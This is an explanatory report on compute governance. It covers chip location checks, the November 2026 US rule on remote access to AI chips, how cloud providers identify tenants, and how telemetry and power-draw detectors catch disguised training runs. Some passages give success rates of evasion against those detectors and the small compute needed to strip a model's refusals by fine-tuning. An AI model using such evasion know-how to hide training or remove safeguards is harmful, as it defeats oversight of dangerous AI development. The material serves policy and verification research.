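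- An attestation by the company, which here appears to mean a written statement and not a chip's signature. This is a declaration.
- A ping, meaning that the chip signals its location when it comes online. This could be technical proof if the chip signs and somebody times the reply. If the chip merely passes on coordinates that an operator entered, it is another declaration.

If vendors can choose among the three, the act might change very little, since a vendor could collect statements much like those in the H200 licences.

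The act had not become law by mid-November, when it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for the defence bill to include restrictions on technology reaching China, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. He could have meant this act or several others.

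The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

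Some caution is warranted because Foster wants the act to pass and the two statements may concern different things. Any company can sign a statement or send an inspector, and making a chip report its approximate country is not much harder. It is much harder to build a system that works against a determined operator, near a border, with few servers. But "infeasible" now seems too strong, because eight months after the association used the word, its best-known member, Nvidia, announced that it would require customers to use a location tool for government audits. "Untested" is fairer, since Nvidia's documentation reports no trial against an operator who is trying to deceive the tool.

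### What a location proves about misuse

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Someone in Beijing can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, which is why BIS issued a separate rule on remote access in November. A user in Malaysia can also use the same chip to break into a hospital's network.

If the developer with 50,000 chips rents them from a neocloud in Johor, Nvidia would learn from Fleet Intelligence that 50,000 chips carry the Johor label and, for the newer generations, that they are genuine. The agent also streams power draw, temperature and utilisation, so Nvidia could see that the chips were busy. Nvidia could not tell from this data whether the developer guards its weights, filters requests, checks its users' identities or plans to publish the model. It would not learn the developer's name unless the neocloud supplied it.

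Proof of location indirectly supports one of the four safeguards. A security firm's test of a building is useful only while the weights and chips remain there. Timing from a distant server can't establish this, since even a 2-millisecond reply only places the chip within a circle 400 km across. With a server inside the building, a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within 10 km, but probably no chip can sign that fast. Someone would also have to check that the server hadn't been moved along with the chips. A surprise visit is probably cheaper and better for this purpose.

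### Chips that need a licence to run

Fleet Intelligence cannot act on what it finds because its agent only reads data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not switch off a chip it discovered in China. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

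Under a renewable licence, a chip could leave the factory with a signed permit for a fixed number of operations. For an H200, 1.5 × 10²² operations would last about 90 days at full speed. Counting operations avoids relying on the computer's clock, which its owner can set back. As the permit ran down, the owner would apply for another, and the vendor or a regulator would sign one for that chip alone if the owner still met the conditions. Without a renewal, the chip would slow down or stop.

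For a compute provider concerned about misuse, licensing chips matters far more than tracking them. A vendor's main weakness is that it cannot take chips back, and a licence that must be renewed would give it something close to a cloud's power to suspend a customer. A chip that never reported in would no longer be a problem either, because it would run out of permits. The vendor could make renewal depend on a recent security test or an audit of the misuse filter. Somebody would still have to carry out the test, since the chip cannot check the filter, but the developer would have a reason to pass it every 90 days.

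Nvidia has argued against such controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's position that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Part of this argument concerns secret backdoors, so it doesn't apply to a licence that every buyer knows about. The security risk is harder to dismiss, because anyone who stole the signing key could issue permits to smugglers, and anyone who blocked renewals could cut off hospitals, banks and AI developers all at once. Foreign buyers might also hesitate to build data centres that a US agency could turn off, and Chinese chipmakers could use this as a selling point.

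Foster is still only planning a bill, and Nvidia says its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Chips ordered today will work for anyone who has them.

### The seller as verifier

Nvidia announced the requirement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he left the post. The questions were about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China, the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of connections to Chinese intelligence.

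House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors on 1 December. Two days later, he conceded at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he denied giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

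That sentence describes what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many chips were diverted. A vendor's liability for diverted chips depends largely on what it knows, and a tool that actually located chips would give it that knowledge. Each alarm could lose Nvidia a customer or, if Nvidia kept selling to that customer, expose it to prosecution. A tool that records whatever location the customer enters produces far fewer alarms. There is no evidence that Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to avoid alarms, and its origin as maintenance software is enough to explain why it works this way. But Nvidia still has an incentive to avoid them, and a regulator that relies on the vendor's data should assume that this incentive has some effect.

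Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made a cruder version of the charge, accusing Huang of having "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As part of its answer, Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. That officer would be better placed to stop a doubtful sale than one who reports only to the chief executive, but would still work for the company that earns the revenue.

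The government is not a fully detached auditor either, because it takes a share of Nvidia's H200 revenue from China and senior officials gave the board input before it reinstated Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang disclosed that President Trump telephoned twice during Huang's absence. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

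Huang said in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and the technology would let others share the work with Nvidia. Only Nvidia can make the chips that sign the replies, but BIS or an independent laboratory could run the servers that time those replies, set the deadline for chips that don't reply, and decide which of those chips to investigate. This would take a few dozen machines in rented data centres and a list of chip identities from Nvidia. The agent's code is already public, so outsiders can check what it collects, but the service that receives the data and returns the verdict belongs to Nvidia.

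## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Location checks cannot stop a company in Beijing from renting chips in Malaysia, and US export law generally permitted such rentals until November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent thousands of them in another country.

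An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement still applies to the chips and not to the rental, so Wiley describes the old position as narrower but not entirely overturned.

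The rule matters here because a provider can't enforce any condition of service unless it knows who its tenants are. Otherwise, a developer it refuses for lacking a misuse filter can return the following week as a new company. The rule does not address misuse filters or stolen weights.

### Why the limit is about 760 chips

For the H200, the calculation is short:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

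That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips in January 2025, which is almost the same TPP per chip as used here. Newer chips are more powerful, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 760 chips would take more than 19 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and about 15 months to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Serving a model takes far less compute. A copy of that model fits on two H200s, so 760 chips could run 380 copies at once, and someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network needs only a fraction of one copy's capacity.

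TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. A tenant that runs 750 H200s continuously for five years stays under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it. Egan and Heim's proposal counted total operations, and by that measure the first tenant's use would be far larger.

The rule counts computing power across "linked data centers" as well as at each site, because a limit on each building alone would be easy to avoid. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese-owned tenant wants 2,000 H200s, and a cloud provider puts a third of them in each of three data centres. Each site provides about 10.5 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the three sites are linked, the total is 31.6 million TPP and the supplier needs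 a licence.

An operator knows whether its own sites form one system, but not whether a tenant also rents 700 chips from each of five competitors. Six unrelated clouds could supply the 4,000 chips in the earlier example. A developer that wanted 50,000 chips would need more than 60 clouds, which is hardly practical for a single training run.

It is also unclear whether an operator should add together chips rented by different customers. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies", while Wiley refers to computing provided to "an entity". A data centre with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 400 H200s, is over the limit under Morrison Foerster's wording but perhaps not under Wiley's. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the counting method to BIS, which will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious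 operator would count both tenants' chips together.

### What a supplier has to know

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided the facts.

Suppose a neocloud in Osaka orders 2,000 H200s. If it shows the seller a signed lease for 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned company, the seller knows enough to need a licence. If it has no tenants yet and says it expects Japanese ones, the seller can probably ship without one, unless something suggests otherwise. If the neocloud then rents 1,000 chips to the Chinese-owned company a year later, the seller has probably done nothing wrong, but the neocloud needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster explains that this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that took no part in the original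 export.

This arrangement sensibly puts a duty on the company that deals with the tenants. But the seller is still safer if it learns little, at least until its ignorance starts to look deliberate. The rule is meant to counter this by requiring data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This is stricter than the H200 licences, under which the seller passes on a description of the buyer's customer checks.

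Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. A neocloud that expects to buy more chips has more to lose from such restrictions than one that already has all the chips it wants, although BIS could presumably also treat continued service without a licence as a violation.

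The rule exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption is hard to check. ByteDance runs recommendation systems and also trains language models, and a provider that only rents out machines would have to rely on ByteDance's word or on indirect signs to tell which is running.

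A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are, so a seller can no longer avoid a licence there by not knowing who will rent the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier files reports.

### Finding out who the tenant is

A provider has to answer four questions about a tenant, and most of the evidence comes from the tenant itself.

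| Question | Evidence | Where it fails | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which legal entity is the customer? | Company register, directors' identity documents | Registers largely repeat what companies file; directors can be hired | Declared, unless someone checks independently |
| Who is its ultimate parent? | Share registers, ownership chart, audited group accounts | Nominee shareholders; places where owners are not public | Declared, or tested if an auditor traces the owners |
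| Is it renting for someone else? | Reseller's customer list, contracts, payment records | The reseller may lie or may not know | Declared, or tested if the contract allows an audit |
| How much does the whole group use? | Chip counts for all related accounts | Accounts with no visible connection; other clouds | Chip counts observed, connections between accounts inferred |

Suppose a Singapore company asks for 300 H200s. The provider looks it up in Singapore's company register, which names the directors and a single shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. An outsider usually cannot look up who owns that holding company, so the provider has to rely on documents from the customer. Audited group accounts are probably the most useful, because a parent normally has to include its subsidiaries in them and an outside firm has checked them. A shell company set up last month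 has no such accounts, which is a reason to ask more questions.

Payment records can contradict the documents. If the first payment comes from an account in Shenzhen, the provider has reason to ask why. But a careful parent company would send the money to its Singapore subsidiary first and have the subsidiary pay.

The provider then looks for related accounts. Two other small companies may also be renting 300 chips each, with each of the three well under the limit. If the same bank account pays for all of them, or the same administrator logs in to all of them, the provider should probably treat them as one tenant with 900 chips and 14.2 million TPP. The provider knows the exact number of chips because it bills for them, but it has to judge whether the accounts are related. An organised tenant can use separate banks, staff and internet addresses to hide the connection.

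Resellers are the weakest point. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese-headquartered companies, so going through a reseller does not remove the need for a licence. But the cloud provider sees only one account, in the reseller's name, and the reseller may have rented part of its capacity to another reseller. The provider's contract can require a list of customers, forbid further subletting and reserve the right to inspect the reseller's records. Without those terms, the provider may know nothing about the company using the chips.

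The test also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which the company can change. A start-up could move its registered office and two executives to Singapore and leave its engineers in Hangzhou. BIS (2026) had already used the headquarters test in its May guidance on chip exports, so exporters have had some practice with it. A provider that wants to know who controls a tenant should also ask where the tenant's staff work and who can give them instructions.

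Screening customers against official lists is easier, but it catches only the names on those lists, so a listed company's subsidiary can pass. BIS wrote a separate rule to extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### The Megaspeed case

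Such questions can remain open for a long time, as they have with Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of Nvidia's difficulties in Congress. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list a month later, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

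Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its main list of restricted companies, until November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. Two years of investigation, with powers no cloud provider has, had not produced a public finding on where the chips went.

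Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. If those reports are right, the delay came partly from officials' reluctance to act on the information they had, as well as from the difficulty of tracing chips.

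Some of the listed companies are hard to identify by name alone. BIS listed seven companies in three countries, and gave "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies. A provider searching for that name would have to work out which company it was dealing with. Another entry, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews. The link isn't apparent from its name, so a provider that checked only the basic entry in Singapore's register could easily miss it.

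Trade statistics suggest that Megaspeed was a small part of a larger problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's records of server exports to China with China's records of servers made in Taiwan. China's total is 75 times larger. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. Many ordinary servers could lawfully take that route.

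The prices are better evidence. Servers arriving in China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is about right for AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value at roughly $11 billion or more in 2026. This is fairly strong evidence that many AI chips reached China, although it does not identify the companies that sent them. It also does not cover rented chips, which stay where they are and never appear in customs data.

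### How the industry has responded

Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers now refuse to supply neoclouds that will rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia previously let customers rent up to half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under that limit, a neocloud with 100,000 chips could have rented out 50,000, about 66 times the rule's new threshold if they were H200s.

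A complete ban is easier to apply than a threshold because nobody has to add up TPP or decide which buildings are linked, though sellers still have to find out who owns each tenant. But a ban also gives a Chinese company that needs only 50 chips a reason to hide its ownership, which it would not have under the rule itself.

Thousands of Nvidia B300 chips have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, according to Stan. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's total of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. These reports show that suppliers can refuse service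 on a large scale when they fear the consequences of supplying, but many suppliers seem to have stopped dealing with whole countries, so the reports are not evidence that they have become good at identifying tenants.

Some objections concern fairness. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres "contestable". An operator that signed a Chinese tenant in 2025 could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and the May 2026 guidance stated that it did not require bona fide operators to stop using their chips. Companies that relied on such statements have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treats their old contracts as violations, but a much weaker one against a licence requirement for future service.

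Other critics question how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told reporters that this was unprecedented in their experience. BIS must now interpret and enforce the 132-page rule.

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group modelled a scenario in which Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In that scenario, the US lead over China in computing power in 2027 grows from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead is 17 times if Chinese chipmakers do badly, but only 5 times if they do well, so Huang's argument has some merit in the long run. However, the model combines three policies, so it can't isolate the effect of the remote-access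 rule.

### Earlier attempts to make clouds identify their customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more direct rule, which would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever its size, and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. The companies would also have had to collect customers' addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from.

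The proposal would have explicitly required US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks, and to stop working with those that did not. Providers would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This reporting requirement comes closer to a misuse safeguard than anything in the November rule, but officials would have learned only that the training was happening, not whether the developer had a filter.

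The department took comments until April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reporting duty for AI training. The identity checks were based mainly on a January 2021 order, which that revocation did not affect. The proposal was still not final later in 2025, and its current status is unclear.

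California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, would have put duties on anyone operating a very large computing cluster. It set the size at 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H200s at 8-bit precision, or 66 times the limit in the November rule. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
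- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records of the internet addresses and times of access;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The last of these is unusually easy to verify, because an inspector can ask the operator to cut off a test account and time how long it takes. The customer's purpose is much harder to establish, because the operator would mostly have had to accept the customer's explanation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. California's AI safety law of 2025, SB 53, left out the duties on cluster operators.

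The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it is not yet law, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December. It could matter most for data centres inside the United States, because the November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. An ordinary sale to a data centre in Texas seems to fall outside that rule. Nanos and colleagues say that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

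## What usage records reveal: workload detection and Microsoft's Unit 8200 review

Once a cloud provider knows who a customer is, it can try to find out what the customer does with the chips. It already has many of the necessary records, because it needs them to bill customers, manage its power supply and find broken machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often used such data to understand customers' jobs and improve their services. A provider can collect everything in the table without opening a customer's files.

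| Record | What the provider can infer | How a tenant could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the tenant can have done | Hardly at all, since the provider allocates the chips |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm | By changing how the job runs, usually at a cost in speed |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | The same |
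| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Whether the job serves outside users or involves machines elsewhere | By sending dummy traffic |
| Storage | How much data the tenant keeps, and in which region | By padding the total; it is much harder to hide data |
| Chip counters, such as load and memory use | What kind of work the chip is doing | By faking the readings, if the tenant controls the software that reports them |

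The provider observes these quantities itself, which is the best grade of evidence for most purposes. But it has to infer from them what the tenant was doing, and that inference can be wrong.

### Counting operations

The simplest inference is how much computing a tenant has done:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's maximum, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. If the developer with 50,000 chips uses H100s and achieves 40%:

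50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,000,000 seconds = 10²⁶ operations

Five million seconds is about 58 days.

The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours, but it has to estimate the rest. At 100% utilisation, which no real training run achieves, the chips would need only 23 days. An H100 is also about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve both times, but an invoice does not show which format the developer used. Readings from the chips' counters can narrow the range.

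The example in Heim and colleagues does not quite fit the formula. In it, 60,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, but those numbers multiply to about 1.6 × 10²⁶. Durations scaled from the example are therefore more than 50% too long. At 34% utilisation, the formula gives 68 days instead of 108 for 50,000 chips, and 54 days instead of 85 for the Chinese start-up's 4,000 H200s.

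A tenant's total computing is also weak evidence of how much went into any single model. In a year, 50,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which could be one very large training run or hundreds of experiments alongside a service for millions of users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how large developers spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before a long run. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, and even that limit fails if the tenant could have trained part of a model with one provider and continued with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

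### Most Claude models fall below the usual threshold

Many proposals use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for giving a developer extra scrutiny. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that many used considerably less, and that Anthropic's total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

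In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). That gave outsiders reason to expect improvement to come from more chips, but better training methods seem to have produced much of it instead.

This is a problem for any scheme, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, in which the provider waits for a customer's total to approach 10²⁶. It also weakens the argument that an evader would need more than ten providers, because a developer that can train a leading model below the threshold doesn't need to split the training among providers.

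The very strongest models may still exceed the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that an equally capable model would take about 10²⁶ with this year's more efficient methods. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If methods become three times as efficient, a model that once took three times the threshold can be trained with an amount of compute right at it.

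One remedy is to lower the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

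Sacks has a point about who a lower threshold would catch. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days but would need four years to reach 10²⁶. Many more companies can rent 2,000 chips than 50,000, and many more clouds can supply them. But a provider that sets its own conditions could ask small tenants for less, perhaps only a declaration and a named contact, and keep the outside audit for large ones. It also need not wait for a tenant's total operations to build up, because it can identify a large developer from an order for 50,000 chips.

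### How training differs from serving

When a model serves users, data passes through it in one direction, from the request to the answer. Training adds two stages after this forward pass. The chips first work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then they update the weights. Thousands of chips repeat this cycle in sync and exchange results each time.

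A large training run keeps chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks, with regular traffic between machines and little data entering or leaving the data centre. A service that runs a trained model for users gets busier when they wake up, and it exchanges data with the outside world all day. Power draw also differs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, because the chips peaked together, while serving left about 21% unused.

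Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider ask the customer what a large job is for, then compare the answer with the records and have staff investigate doubtful cases. Early results in classifying jobs from such records are encouraging. In 2022, MIT researchers released the Supercloud dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing ten types of AI model.

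That was an easier test than a commercial cloud would face. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and none of the jobs was disguised as another kind of work. Heim and colleagues also worried that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 lawful jobs a month would wrongly report about 50 of them.

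### Detecting a tenant who disguises the job

In 2026 researchers began testing detectors against people who were trying to fool them. The largest of these studies, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip. The researchers took readings once a second from nine built-in counters, which measure things like power, temperature and memory use and can be read without slowing the job. From these readings alone, a classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

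The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It caught every type of disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they removed each type from its training data in turn, and it still identified 95.2% on average. When opponents had studied its inner workings and used a type it had not been trained on, it caught only 43% to 87% of their attempts.

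A provider should therefore keep the details of its detector secret and expect to update it. But the results favour the provider more than the 43% suggests. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several chips, probably because chips that train together have to exchange data in ways that are hard to conceal. A developer training a large model has to use many chips.

The counters are useful only if their readings are genuine. A provider that controls the underlying system can protect them, but a tenant who rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may be able to report false readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals in a chip's timing and memory behaviour that would remain useful even if neither the chip nor the computer around it could be trusted. The other approach is to measure from outside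 the machine.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. The tenant's software can change the probe's readings only by changing the work itself. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and classified them with 97% accuracy even when the language model was new to the detector. Training was recognisable mainly by the weight update, a short, quieter phase at the end of each cycle.

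The researchers added 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. For three of the methods, a detector trained on the other three caught at least 99% of the disguised training. For the remaining method, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the language model. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. At that rate, the developer's 58-day run would take between 80 and 190 days. That delay may deter a company racing its competitors, but probably not a government with spare chips.

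Both detectors must learn to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead records the current that an H200 draws during permitted work and flags anything different. This works well when a tenant has promised only to serve a model, because the provider does not have to predict how the tenant might cheat. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

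One false alarm in 8.8 hours is impressive for a single chip, but across 50,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the same rate would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together. This is reasonable for detecting a large training run but would miss a small one.

The method also depends on a recording that includes all of the permitted work and nothing else. If the recording omits something the tenant legitimately does, the monitor raises constant false alarms, which are annoying but obvious. If the tenant secretly trains a model while the provider is making the recording, the monitor can end up treating training as permitted and not flagging it. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures but not all. A developer that changes its models every few weeks would presumably need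 a new recording each time.

None of these three studies used more than eight chips together, and two used only one. A provider would rather read one meter for the whole building than attach a probe to every chip, but the building's signal is much less clear. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that one dominant training run shares the meter with many smaller ones, whose rhythms fall in the same range. A detector must distinguish this combined signal from the one the same data centre would produce if serving replaced the dominant run.

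A compute provider could use this kind of detection to decide when to recheck a tenant's misuse safeguards. If the contract requires an outside test of the misuse filter before each new model launches, the provider can ask for the test when it sees a long training run end. It could also challenge a tenant that promised only to serve an approved model and then began training another.

### What the records leave out

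Training a model on novels can produce the same bills, power readings and network traffic as training one on virology papers. Safety tests are also hard to identify from these records because, like ordinary use, they consist of sending a model questions and reading the answers.

Removing safeguards is also hard to spot because it can take so little computing. Suppose a developer weakens a model's refusals by training it a little further, on 10 million tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

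6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A single server with eight H100s could finish the job in about 22 minutes at 40% utilisation. A good detector might correctly identify the job as training, but developers run short jobs like this all day, for example to improve a model's French. The job uses less than a twenty-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so no threshold a provider could plausibly set would single it out.

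The developer could fill some of these gaps from its own logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the user, chip type and hours for every job, along with the code and datasets for research jobs and the model for serving jobs. An auditor would then check a published summary. In one of their illustrative summaries, classifiers that screen for misuse take 4% of all computing. For a developer with 50,000 chips, that would be equivalent to 2,000 chips, and an auditor could ask to see those classifier jobs.

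A cloud provider could add a simple check to such an audit by comparing the chip-hours it billed with the developer's log. If the log accounts for only 90% of them, the developer has to explain the rest. The comparison would not reveal falsely labeled jobs or chips rented elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

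### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft had to rely on its own records in a dispute over what an Israeli military customer was storing on Azure. It had first reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's use of its technology after employees and members of the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza. On 15 May 2025, the company said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence so far that the ministry had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people, or had broken the terms of service. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

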